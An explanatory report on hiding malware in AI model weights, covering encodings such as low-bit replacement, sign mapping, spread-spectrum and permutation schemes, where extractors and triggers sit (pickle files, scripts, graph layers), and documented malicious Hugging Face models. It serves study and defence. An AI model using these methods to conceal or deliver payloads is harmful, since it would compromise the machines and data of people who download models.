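# Hidden code in AI model files that runs only when a condition is met: triggers, extraction and detection

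## What a model file contains and what hidden code needs in order to run

Most people who use a trained AI model download it from a public repository such as Hugging Face and run it on their own machines. *GrayShield* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models. The download consists mostly of numbers, many of which can change slightly without visibly affecting the model's performance. A malicious publisher can therefore alter these numbers to store other data in the file, including a program. The program does nothing until code on the user's machine rebuilds and starts it. If that code starts it only when a chosen condition holds, the model can pass every test in which the condition does not arise.

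The idea comes from steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object. In *Stegomalware*, Suarez-Tangil, Tapiador and Peris-Lopez (2014) gave that name to smartphone malware that hides its malicious component in an app's own pictures, documents or databases and extracts it only when the app runs. The word now covers any malicious software hidden inside harmless-looking data. A survey by Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021) found that real attacks usually hide the malware in pictures. In *StegoNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to neural networks.

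### Weights, graph and code

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a picture as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, adds up the products, adds one more stored number, and applies a fixed function f to the result:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

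The x's are the incoming values. The w's and b are the stored numbers that training has set. This report calls them all weights. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 61 million weights.

To run the model somewhere else, a user needs the weights and a description of the computation, called the graph, which specifies the layers, their order and the operation each one performs. Packing the graph and weights for storage is called serialization, and unpacking them into memory is called deserialization. In the version of Google's TensorFlow software that Liu and colleagues used, a saved model consisted of three files. One held the graph and its operations, one listed where each array of weights begins, and one held the weight values.

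Some packages also contain executable code. A publisher may include a script that prepares the input or defines an unusual layer, and some file formats allow instructions to run during deserialization. A programmer can read this code, which is usually tiny compared with the weights, but nobody can judge whether 61 million weights are right by reading them.

### How a weight is stored

The traditional format for a weight is the 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. The first bit gives the sign s. The next eight bits give the exponent e, which sets the rough size of the number, and the last 23 bits give the fraction f, which fills in the detail. For ordinary values the number is

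(−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(e − 127)

where 1.f means a one followed by the fraction bits after the binary point.

A weight of 0.02 is typical in size. In one unit with 2,048 weights that Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) examined in *EvilModel*, all the values lay between −0.0258 and 0.0286. In binary floating point, 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its stored exponent is 121. The table shows how much this weight can change when someone overwrites different parts of it.

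| Bits overwritten | Effect on a weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | moves by about 0.000000002 |
| Last 8 fraction bits | moves by at most 0.0000005, or 0.002% |
| Last 16 fraction bits | moves by at most 0.00012, or 0.6% |
| All 23 fraction bits | lands somewhere between 0.0156 and 0.0313 |
| First exponent bit | becomes about 7 × 10³⁶ |

The change in the last row would wreck the model. Those in the first two make no practical difference, because each unit sums hundreds or thousands of products, and tiny errors in both directions largely cancel. A classifier can absorb further error because its answer depends only on which class scores highest. Networks tolerate much larger changes than those in the first two rows. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 19 to 27 of the 32 bits could carry other data, depending on the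 model.

Most large language models have less room for hidden data in each weight. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the mainstream frameworks used 32-bit numbers, but the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that *ZipServ* (2026) analyses store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits (*LCT*, 2026). This is the layout of a 32-bit number without its last 16 bits, which affected the value least. Changing the final bit of a BF16 weight of 0.02 moves it by 0.6%, as much as overwriting the last 16 bits did in the 32-bit format. Many models store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which *Huff-LLM* (2025) describes as a way to reduce model size. Early results on 32-bit image classifiers therefore do not transfer directly to current language models, although having billions of weights makes up for much of the lost room in each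 one.

*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured the weights of recent language models and found that the sign and fraction bits were close to random, while the eight exponent bits held only about 2.6 bits of information. Encrypted or compressed data also looks random, so when it is hidden in the fraction bits, it resembles the bits it replaced.

### Carrier, payload, extractor, trigger

A computer running a classifier uses the weights as numbers to multiply and add, and never executes their bytes as instructions. A program stored in the weights therefore can't run unless other code extracts it and runs it.

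To see what else an attacker needs, suppose someone hides a 3,000-byte text file in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights. The text is 24,000 bits long, so they replace the last bit of each of 24,000 weights with one bit of the text. This involves fewer than one weight in a thousand, and about half of those already had the right bit. The classifier is the **carrier**, the text is the **payload**, and the rule for which bit goes where is the **encoding**.

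The text will not appear on screen by itself, so the hider needs an **extractor**, ordinary code that reads the 24,000 weights in the agreed order, collects their last bits, joins them into bytes and opens the result as a text file. The hider also wants the text to appear only in a particular case, for example when the classifier is given an image of a chessboard. The extractor therefore checks the classifier's output first and continues only if it matches the output that a chessboard produces. This condition is the **trigger**. A tester who gives the classifier ten thousand photographs of dogs and cars will get correct labels and no text.

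The example becomes an attack if the text is replaced with a malicious program that is run rather than opened. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the whole attack in a laboratory test on a small Nvidia computer, using a chessboard image as the trigger. Their modified model extracted its payload, which deleted user data, ran remote code and then halted the machine.

An attack does not need a trigger. In Wang and colleagues' design, the extractor can run the payload immediately or wait for a predetermined condition. That condition can depend on the model's input, as with the chessboard, or on the machine and its surroundings, such as the date or location. A payload that runs immediately also runs if someone first tests the model on an isolated machine, where they could see it.

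An attack needs the extractor, but its location varies between published designs. Wang and colleagues assume that a program already running on the victim's machine fetches the model, then rebuilds and verifies the payload. This attacker already has access and uses the model only to deliver a large payload discreetly. Liu and colleagues assume no such access. They placed the trigger and the extractor inside the model package, in the code for softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

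*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) assumes a third arrangement, in which a small "bootstrap" routine runs when the user loads the model. The routine reads the weights, rebuilds the payload and executes it. It contains only general operations on arrays of numbers and no malicious bytes of its own, so a scanner that compares files with known malware has nothing to match. But the routine is still code in a place where code can run, so a reviewer can find the attack without decoding the payload by noticing that a loading script turns weights into bytes and executes them.

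Conversely, hidden data without an extractor is not an attack. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues searched 54,642 Android apps for stegomalware. A detection tool reported hidden content in images from more than 5,000 of the apps, but in the apps they inspected by hand, they found no code that extracted it while the app ran. They thought watermarks were a natural explanation for some of these detections and that the rest were probably false alarms.

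### Behavioural backdoors

The word "trigger" has an older use in AI security, for the cue that sets off a behavioural backdoor, which is an unwanted response that an attacker trains into the model itself. For example, the attacker might add pictures with a small yellow square to the training data and label them all "cat". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures as accurately as before, but labels any picture with a yellow square "cat". Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on such backdoors and present their own threat as separate.

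The separation is sound because the two attacks do different things. A behavioural backdoor changes the model's output, and the damage depends on what people or other software do with that output. A payload is a separate program that, once running, can do whatever the user's account permits, such as reading files, deleting them or opening network connections. Meanwhile, the model may still label pictures correctly. Defenders also have to look for different things, because a behavioural backdoor has no extractor or stored program, only weights that together produce the wrong answer when the trigger appears.

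The distinction between hidden code and a behavioural backdoor is less clear in two cases. For one of its triggers, *StegoNet* retrains the model's last layer so that a chosen object reliably produces a chosen ranking of scores. This trained response resembles a backdoor, but it only provides the signal, and separate code acts on it. A behavioural backdoor can also cause code to run if software executes a language model's output as commands. The model then generates that code as output, rather than an extractor recovering it from bytes in the file.

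### The usual threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the victim will do. Research on hidden code in models has used much the same threat model since 2020. The attacker is an unknown publisher who prepares and uploads the model but has no other access to the user's machine. The user downloads the model, finds that it performs well and starts using it.

Liu and colleagues assumed that the user is a non-expert who cares mainly about accuracy but has an isolated machine with a firewall, anti-malware software and tools for detecting hidden data. The attacker cannot reach the machine over the internet or communicate with the model after deployment, so the trigger had to be something the model's camera could see.

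Wood and Stringer drop the assumption that the user is naive, since experts also download models to try them out. They also allow for deployment in the cloud. In their account, the publisher gains trust by presenting the model as an adapted version of a well-known one or by posing as a respected organisation. The model has to perform as well as one without hidden code and get past malware scanners. The payload has to decode and run during a normal stage of deployment, typically while the model loads.

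Wood and Stringer make two important assumptions, that the user will not fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or quantize it (round its weights to a smaller format). Both steps are common, and both change the weights, which may damage a payload. The assumptions therefore favour the attacker, and results that depend on them apply to a careless user who runs the model exactly as downloaded.

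If the attacker has no foothold on the machine and cannot send anything after the model is delivered, the payload, extractor and trigger must all come with the model, where a defender can examine them before it runs. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues noticed the same trade-off in phone apps. An app that carries the hidden payload, the key and the decoding routine needs no outside server, but it is easier to detect because it contains all three. They also described apps that download some or all of these parts after installation, and a model on a machine with an open internet connection could be used in a similar way.

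*GrayShield* cites a 2024 study by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli that manually confirmed 14 malicious model files on Hugging Face. But Wood and Stringer report that real attacks through compromised models have so far typically kept the payload in code and data separate from the weights.

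## How payload bytes are stored in weights and how much fits

The simplest kind of encoding hides a text file in the least significant bits of ResNet-50's weights. Hiding a program is harder because one wrong bit can keep it from starting, rather than just causing a typo. The extracted payload must match the original exactly, and the model must still work with the payload inside it.

Researchers have published four kinds of methods for storing a payload in weights. An attacker can overwrite the low-order bits of the weights, match the payload to existing values, spread a faint signal over many weights, or reorder the weights without changing their values.

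### Replacing low-order bits and bytes

The last bits of a 32-bit weight barely affect its value, so payload bits can replace them. Liu and colleagues measured how many bits of each weight they could overwrite before a classifier lost accuracy. They found 21 spare bits per weight in AlexNet, 20 in GoogLeNet, 19 in VGG-16 and 16 in ResNet-50. AlexNet's 227 MB file could therefore hold 152 MB of payload. They estimated that most realistic malicious programs are around 100 KB, so a large image classifier of that period had room for more than a thousand of them.

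Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the largest set of tests in *EvilModel 2.0* (2021), the longer version of their first paper. They built 550 carriers from 19 real malware samples of between 8 KB and 19.9 MB and ten classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version of the encoding stored the payload in the last two of a weight's four bytes, and another used the last three. The table gives some of their results for the larger payloads.

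| Carrier and file size | Payload | Accuracy before | Two bytes replaced | Three bytes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 548 MB | 19.9 MB | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50, 98 MB | 19.9 MB | 76.1% | 76.1% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18, 45 MB | 19.9 MB | 69.8% | 69.7% | 37.6% |
| MobileNet, 13.6 MB | 5.4 MB | 71.9% | 71.9% | 12.0% |
| SqueezeNet, 4.7 MB | 2.3 MB | 58.2% | 58.2% | 2.6% |

The two-byte version barely reduced performance in any network where the payload fitted. In SqueezeNet the payload took up 48.52% of the file, close to this version's maximum of 50%.

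The difference between the two columns comes from the third byte, which contains the seven most significant fraction bits and the last exponent bit. In an example from Wang and colleagues, overwriting this byte as well can change a weight of −0.01176 to anywhere between −0.0078 and −0.0313. A very large network tolerates even changes of this size because the payload changes only a small share of its weights.

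Liu and colleagues got much worse results on small networks. With a payload of only 0.36 MB in the low-order bits, MobileNet's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 0.2% and SqueezeNet's from 57.5% to 0.7%, little better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The number format is a likely reason for MobileNet's drop. Their copy stored each weight in 8 bits, so it had no unimportant bytes to overwrite, whereas the copy in the table above used 32 bits per weight.

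The SqueezeNet result is harder to explain. Their copy had 1.24 million weights in 4.6 MB, or nearly four bytes per weight. That is similar to the copy in which Wang and colleagues later hid six times as much without loss. Spread evenly, 0.36 MB is less than three bits per weight, and changing the last three fraction bits of a 32-bit number changes its value by less than one part in a million. Either the payload went into more important bits, or the weights had less real precision than the file size suggests. Together, the two papers support the conclusion that weights with few bits have little room for a payload, while a small network with 32-bit weights can have plenty.

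An attacker can also recover lost accuracy by retraining. Liu and colleagues describe a method called resilience training, which overwrites whole weights at chosen positions with the payload, then retrains all the other weights to compensate. On 8-bit MobileNet, this kept accuracy at 71.2% with the 0.36 MB payload, but accuracy fell to 6.1% with a 2.3 MB payload. They put the limit at about 15% of the file. In their first paper, Wang and colleagues reported embedding 36.9 MB in a 178 MB AlexNet, or 21% of the file, with an accuracy loss of less than 1%.

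That AlexNet figure depends heavily on where the payload goes. *EvilModel 2.0*, which gives a fuller account, reports that it also relied on retraining and that all of the payload went into the last hidden layer. Wang and colleagues could overwrite half of the 4,096 units in that layer and still get 93.1% accuracy, down from 93.75%. In the layer before it, accuracy fell below 93% after they overwrote only 40 units. The task was also easy. The network sorted small pictures of clothes into ten classes, which leaves a network of AlexNet's size with a great deal of spare capacity.

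Almost any change to the weights breaks a payload of this kind. Liu and colleagues hid 0.41 MB in AlexNet and then trained the network further. Training only the output layer flipped 8.3% of the payload bits, enough to break a program stored without error correction. Training every layer flipped 50.2%, so nothing of the payload was left, since random bits would also be wrong half the time.

### Matching the payload to existing values and signs

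Liu and colleagues designed two more encodings for compressed networks, where overwriting weights does too much damage. Both work by finding weights that already match the payload.

Value-mapping cuts the payload into short pieces, for instance of six bits, and searches the network for weights whose fraction bits match or nearly match each piece, so only the near matches need changing. With a 2.3 MB payload, MobileNet's accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 6.1% for resilience training. That is still a clear drop in accuracy, and the method can store less as the weights become less precise. In a heavily compressed AlexNet, it could not store any payload larger than 0.77 MB.

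Sign-mapping represents each payload bit using only the sign of a weight. Suppose positive stands for 0 and negative for 1, and five weights are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.5. The weights at positions 2, 4 and 5 already encode the payload 110, so no weight has to change.

However, the extractor needs the list of positions. In the same five weights, positions 1, 2 and 3 give the payload 010. The weights are identical in both cases, so the payloads differ only because the lists differ, and the list must contain at least as much information as the payload. Wang and colleagues judged the list too large for the method to be practical. The attacker also has to write a new extractor for every payload, as Wood and Stringer point out, and has to get a large table of positions onto the user's machine along with the model.

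A weight's sign can store at most one bit. Liu and colleagues calculate that this gives 17 MB in VGG-19, 3 MB in ResNet-50 and 0.15 MB in SqueezeNet. They found no significant loss of accuracy in any network where the payload fitted, which is expected if the weights stay the same. The accuracy figures still vary by about a percentage point, and ResNet-18 went from 70.7% to 69.5% in one case. They attribute this to randomness in testing, so small differences elsewhere in their tables are weak evidence of a real effect.

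The main advantage of storing payload bits in the signs of weights is that they survive retraining. When Liu and colleagues retrained every layer of AlexNet, no signs in the payload flipped, while a payload stored by value-mapping lost 35.5% of its bits. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, which isn't enough to flip the sign of a large weight.

Wang and colleagues ranked the methods with a score that rises with the share of the file a payload fills and falls with lost accuracy and extra work. Replacing two bytes came first with 1.69, value-mapping scored 1.15, and sign-mapping came last with 0.36. The score leaves out whether the payload survives, and ranking by survival would nearly reverse the order. An attacker therefore has reason to follow the ranking only if they expect users to run the model exactly as downloaded, without adapting it first.

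### Spreading a faint signal over many weights

The first two families tie each piece of the payload to a particular weight, so damage to that weight damages the payload. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a technique from military radio. A sender can spread a message so thinly over a wide band of frequencies that it looks like background noise, and a receiver who knows the pattern can add the pieces back together. The paper's encoding, MaleficNet 2.0, spreads the payload across the weights in the same way.

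Take one payload bit b, written as +1 or −1, and a block of s weights. The attacker generates a random pattern c of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and adds γbc to the weights, where γ is a small number. To read the bit, the extractor multiplies each altered weight w′ by its entry in the pattern and adds up the results:

c₁w′₁ + … + cₛw′ₛ = sγb + (c₁w₁ + … + cₛwₛ)

Every weight contributes γ to the first term in the same direction, so that term grows in proportion to s. The term in brackets sums the original weights with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows only with the square root of s. With enough weights, the first term is larger than the bracketed one, and the sign of the sum gives the bit.

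For example, with 10,000 weights of typical size 0.01 and γ set to 0.001, the payload bit contributes 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 to the sum. The original weights contribute about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, positive or negative. Setting 1,000 of the weights to zero would lower the signal from 10 to 9, and the bit would still be readable.

Many bits share each block of weights, because using 10,000 weights for a single bit would be wasteful. In an example from Hitaj and colleagues, 100 bits share 600 weights, with a different pattern for each bit. The patterns interfere with one another, so some bits come out wrong. To make these errors repairable, the attacker adds an error-correcting code before embedding the payload. The code consists of extra bits, computed from the payload, that let the extractor find and fix a limited number of mistakes. Hitaj and colleagues used a code that doubles the length of the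 payload. At these settings each payload bit needs about twelve weights, whereas two-byte replacement stores sixteen bits in a single weight.

Accuracy falls as the payload takes up more of the network's capacity. VGG-16, with well over 100 million weights, dropped from 73.4% to 71.7% on ImageNet with the largest payload Hitaj and colleagues tried, 1.88 MB. ResNet-101 dropped from 77.0% to 74.5% with 0.59 MB and lost more than ten points with the next larger payload, which they counted as failure. They describe the loss on image tasks as about two points at most where the network has enough room, but their own results show larger losses close to the limit. DenseNet, with 7 million weights, lost almost ten points with a payload of 0.08 MB.

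In return, the payload survives changes to the weights that destroy payloads stored by the earlier methods. Hitaj and colleagues retrained a carrier network on three new tasks in succession and still recovered the whole payload. They also report that it survives pruning, which sets many individual weights to zero. All of these tests used their smallest payload, about 20 KB, which leaves most of the network's capacity free for redundancy. A network filled close to its limit would tolerate less change, but the tests do not measure how much less.

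Two common operations break the encoding. Removing whole units from the network makes the extractor match its pattern against the wrong weights, and quantizing the model after the payload is embedded can overwhelm the faint signal with rounding error.

### Reordering rows and columns

The three families so far use the values of the weights. The fourth uses their order, which a network mostly does not care about.

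Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the next layer multiplies A's output by 3 and B's by 5 before adding them. If someone swaps A and B and also swaps the 3 and the 5, the next layer gets the same sum. The same holds for any number of units. If W₁ holds the weights going into a layer and W₂ the weights coming out of it, and P is a matrix that rearranges the units, then

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

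The function f acts on each unit separately, so rearranging the units before or after applying f gives the same result, and Pᵀ then undoes P. This is the permutation symmetry of networks. A layer with n units can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

In September 2026, Wood and Stringer published PermaNet, an encoding built on this symmetry. The attacker and the extractor use the same rule for sorting the rows of a weight matrix by their contents, and the same numbering of all the possible row orders. The attacker treats the payload as one very large number and puts the rows into the order with that number. The extractor sorts the rows by the rule, works out which order they arrived in, and recovers the payload from that order's number. It doesn't need the original model or a list specific to the payload.

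The order of n distinct rows can store log₂(n!) bits, rounded down. Three rows have six possible orders, and log₂ 6 is about 2.58, so they can store two bits. Twenty-six rows have about 4 × 10²⁶ orders and can store 88 bits. Capacity grows faster than the number of rows because each added row can go in more positions than the one before. The 26 rows store an average of 3.4 bits each, while the 14,336 units in one layer of the language model Mistral 7B store an average of 12.4 bits each, or 177,267 bits in total.

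Those units sit in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each block's units can be ordered independently, so Mistral's 32 layers hold 32 × 177,267 = 5,672,544 bits. Mistral represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers that passes from layer to layer. The positions in this list are also interchangeable, provided that every layer uses the same new order. Because the whole model shares this one order, it adds only 43,250 bits, bringing the total to 714 KB.

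The table gives the capacities that Wood and Stringer calculated for several models.

| Model | Capacity |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 714 KB |
| Llama 3 8B | 714 KB |
| Codestral 22B | 1.4 MB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.7 MB |

GPT-OSS 120B holds more than a Llama model over three times its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for any one token. It has 128 blocks in each of 36 layers, for a total of 4,608 blocks whose orders can be chosen separately. The figures for this model and the two largest Llama models are only calculations, since Wood and Stringer could not run models of that size.

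Wood and Stringer tested the full capacity on Mistral 7B by encoding an animated picture, padded to exactly 714,470 bytes. They recovered it perfectly. In exact arithmetic, the model's answers would not have changed. But computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. They ran the original and altered models on 500 sentences and compared their predictions for the next token. The top choice was the same at 98.7% of positions.

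For comparison, the mildest ordinary 8-bit quantized copy of Mistral agreed with the original at 98.4% of positions on the same test, and a copy made with another 8-bit method agreed at 94.9%. On a measure that compares the full set of probabilities, the carrier was further from the original than the mildest 8-bit copy but much closer than the other one. A user would be unlikely to notice a change of this size. In a repeat of the experiment on TinyLlama with 32-bit arithmetic, agreement on the top choice rose to 100%, which confirms that rounding caused the carrier's disagreements with the original. These tests measure how far the predictions move, not how well the model does its job, so the results are not directly comparable with the accuracy figures for the other encodings.

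PermaNet is easy to break. Its extractor sorts rows by their contents, which quantization and pruning alter, and a small change can put two rows in the wrong order and corrupt the number. Wood and Stringer leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work. The payload is stored only in the order of the units, so shuffling them again erases it without affecting the model.

### Large language models and low-precision formats

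The most striking capacity figures come from 32-bit image classifiers and are now mostly of historical interest. The 48.52% result used the last 16 bits of each weight, which BF16 drops, so converting a 32-bit carrier to BF16 removes the payload. In a model already in BF16, the last byte of a weight is the byte whose loss brought SqueezeNet down to 2.6%. Wang and colleagues found that two bytes per weight were enough for a network to work, so they recommended that software vendors lower the default precision.

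Even so, a language model with 7 billion weights would have room for 875 MB in the last bit of each weight alone. Changing that bit would alter each weight about as little as replacing two bytes of a 32-bit number, which caused no visible loss in the image classifiers. Language models may not tolerate the change equally well, so they need to be measured separately.

Hitaj and colleagues tested MaleficNet 2.0 on Llama-2, a BF16 language model with 7 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the original model scored 45.3%, and versions carrying payloads of up to 1.88 MB scored between 44.3% and 46.3%. This is good evidence that a payload can go into a BF16 model unnoticed. The test gives little indication of how much would fit, because 1.88 MB is only about 0.01% of a 14 GB file.

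This much capacity may be enough for an attacker, since twelve of the 19 malware samples in *EvilModel 2.0* are smaller than 1 MB. By size alone, PermaNet could fit five of the samples into TinyLlama, eleven into Mistral 7B and all but the largest into GPT-OSS 120B. In a file of many gigabytes, whether the payload is still intact when the extractor reads it matters more than the share of the file it can fill. That share was a sensible measure when the carrier was a 5 MB image classifier.

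Low precision helps the defender only if the rounding happens after the attacker has added the payload. Hitaj and colleagues write that quantizing a carrier destroys their payload and those of the earlier methods. Sign-mapping is a likely exception, because rounding can turn a small positive weight into zero but not into a negative number. But users often download a model that someone else has already quantized, and Hitaj and colleagues expect attackers to reduce the precision first and add the payload afterwards. Their support for this is the Llama-2 test, which used BF16, a much finer format than 8-bit or 4-bit integers.

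There is less evidence for those coarser formats. The 8-bit MobileNet results suggest that overwriting bits does far more damage in them. PermaNet needs rows that differ from one another and a sorting rule that works on rounded values. Wood and Stringer think someone could design such a rule for quantized models but have not built one.

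## How the stored bytes become a running program

The extractor that rebuilds and starts a payload can be in the model file, a script supplied with the weights, an operation in the model's computation graph, or other software on the user's machine. Its location determines when it can run.

### Where the extractor can sit

Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. The best-known example is the format used by PyTorch, a library for building and running neural networks. Hitaj and colleagues explain that PyTorch saves a model as a zip archive, in which one entry describes the model's structure and the others hold its arrays of weights. The description is stored in pickle, a common format for Python objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it reads them. Those instructions can call ordinary Python functions,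 including ones that start other programs.

An extractor in a pickle file therefore runs while the model loads, before the user has given the model any input. A defender can find it by using software to list the file's instructions without running them. ReversingLabs, a software security company, makes a scanner that flags pickle instructions for executing code, creating new processes or opening network connections. The company notes that such code is not always malicious, and recommends that publishers document any custom loading steps and keep them separate from the stored model.

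A publisher can also put the extractor in an ordinary script beside the weights. The user may run the script by following the publisher's instructions, or the software that loads the model may call it. The extractor can act when the model loads or during inference, when the model processes an input. Scripts are the easiest of the four places to inspect because a programmer can read them. But a script can download more code, which the publisher can change after the script has been reviewed.

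The third place is the graph. Keras, a library for building TensorFlow models, offers a "Lambda" layer that holds a function written by the model's developer. The security company JFrog warns in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that such a layer can run malicious code. An operation in the graph runs each time the model processes an input, so an extractor there can examine the data passing through. StegoNet used this position to recognise the chessboard from the classifier's scores. JFrog adds that just loading a Keras model through the standard library can lead to code execution, so code in the graph may run before inference.

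A defender can list the operations in a graph and look for any that the publisher wrote. The defender also has to check that operations with standard names run the standard code, because StegoNet put its extractor in the code for softmax, which almost every classifier contains.

Finally, the extractor can belong to other software, as in EvilModel, where a program already on the machine fetches the model. Hitaj and colleagues attacked federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one shared model on their own data. Each participant sends its changes to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back to everyone. In tests with 100 participants, a single malicious one could get a payload into the shared model, often in one round of averaging. But the server controls how the model is packaged, so the attacker cannot add an extractor to the file and needs other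 software to extract the payload.

Hitaj and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a harmless-looking companion app that reads the shared model, rebuilds the payload and runs it. They expect such an app to pass an app store's checks, because it would need only arithmetic and the ability to start a program. They left building and testing the app to future work.

| Location of the extractor | When it can act | What a defender can inspect |
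|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the model file | While the file loads | The instructions, listed without running them |
| Script beside the weights | When the user or the model software runs it | The source code and anything it downloads |
| Custom operation in the graph | At inference, and sometimes at load | The operations and the code behind them |
| Other software on the machine | Whenever that software runs | That software, since the model file may contain no code |

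When code runs also limits which triggers it can use. Code that runs during loading can read the date or the machine's name, but not an input the user supplies later. It has to start the payload immediately, use an environmental trigger, or leave code in memory that checks later inputs. An extractor in the graph can check both the machine and the input, so its trigger can depend on either, and loading the model on an isolated machine without running it may reveal nothing.

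### Does the attacker already need a foothold?

When the first EvilModel paper appeared in 2021, the cybersecurity researcher Lukasz Olejnik doubted that the method would help an attacker much. He told Vice, in *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI’s ‘Neurons’ and It Worked Scarily Well*, that the need for a custom extractor meant that "targeted systems may already be under attacker control". Someone who already controls a machine has less need to hide more malware on it. He also pointed out that security software could catch the payload once the extractor turned it back into an ordinary program.

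This is a strong objection to EvilModel, because the attacker must get the extractor onto the machine by some other means before the model arrives, and that is the hard part of the attack. Hiding a second program in the weights may still be useful on a network where a large download from an unknown server would attract attention but a model download would not.

MaleficNet 2.0 avoids the problem by putting the extractor in the model file. In the proof of concept by Hitaj and colleagues, the extractor is a function among the file's pickle instructions, and it runs when the user opens the file with PyTorch's standard loading function. The extractor lets the model finish loading, so the user receives a working network, and then reads the weights, recovers the payload and runs it. The attacker therefore needs no earlier access to the machine.

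At the time of the original work, anyone who loaded a PyTorch model in the usual way was exposed. On 29 January 2025, PyTorch changed the default settings of its loading function to block code execution. This form of the attack now requires an older version of PyTorch or a user who overrides the new default. Hitaj and colleagues note that their method still works in the second case.

Even before that change, the proof of concept answered only part of Olejnik's objection. If an attacker can run code when a model loads, that code can contain the malware or download it from the internet. Hiding the malware in the weights is worth the effort only if it gets past a defence that would stop those simpler methods.

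One such defence is a scanner that looks for known malicious programs, since the generic extractor that Wood and Stringer describe contains none. The extractor does not need to be given the payload's length, because the first few bits of the payload can hold it. In Mistral 7B, 23 bits are enough for any possible length. PermaNet's extractor could therefore stay the same from one payload to the next, whereas MaleficNet's needs the random seed behind its patterns, the payload's length and a hash (a short fingerprint that confirms the payload is intact).

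Hitaj and colleagues found some evidence that the concealment works against scanners of this kind. None of the 32 antivirus engines they tried recognised the malware in the weights, although most recognised the same programs in their ordinary form.

If many attackers use the same generic extractor, a defender who finds one copy can search for the others, although attackers could rewrite it. More importantly, a scanner that checks whether a model file can start a program will flag a file containing the extractor, whatever the payload is. Wood and Stringer present PermaNet as a way of storing data and assume that some existing weakness will let the extractor run.

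Olejnik's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. The attacker needs some way to run code on the machine, though not control of it in advance. Hiding a payload in the weights doesn't provide a way to run code, but it can conceal what that code will do next. Hiding the payload is most useful on a machine that can't reach the internet, where the payload has to arrive with the model. On a connected machine, it's usually simpler to download the payload, as the best-documented recent attack did.

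### Malicious models found on public repositories

Security companies have found malicious models on Hugging Face every year or so since 2024. JFrog's scanner examines new models several times a day. In 2024, the company counted about 100 models with harmful payloads, after removing false positives. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras.

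The figure of 100 overstates the number of attacks. JFrog itself writes that most of these payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator on a Mac. JFrog told Ars Technica that ten of the models were truly malicious, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024).

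In one model that JFrog describes in detail, the pickle instructions opened a connection to a remote server as the model loaded, giving whoever ran the server control of the user's machine. The code used one method on Windows and another on other systems. Even this case may have been an experiment, since the server's address belonged to a South Korean research network and a closely related model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake secrets to see what the operator would do. The operator sent no commands during the day that the connection lasted.

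In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two more PyTorch models with malicious code in their pickle instructions. Both were set up to connect to a fixed address and hand over control of the machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new technique than a campaign against real users, because they did not imitate any popular model.

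*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a clearly criminal case from May 2026. A copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model told users to run a script that came with the model. On Windows, the script fetched instructions from a public website and used them to download a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The stolen data went to a server the attackers had chosen.

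The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit two patterns typical of automatic generation. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

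None of these attacks hid its payload in the weights. The malicious code in the 2024 example and the 2025 models was in the pickle instructions, and in 2026 a separate script downloaded the malware. Wood and Stringer likewise state that real attacks have typically kept their payloads outside the weights. Attacks that did hide a payload there could have gone unnoticed, because a scanner that looks for suspicious code would not recognise it. But a working attack would also need an extractor, and scanners examine most of the places where it could be. They would be much more likely to miss a hidden payload if its extractor were in separate software.

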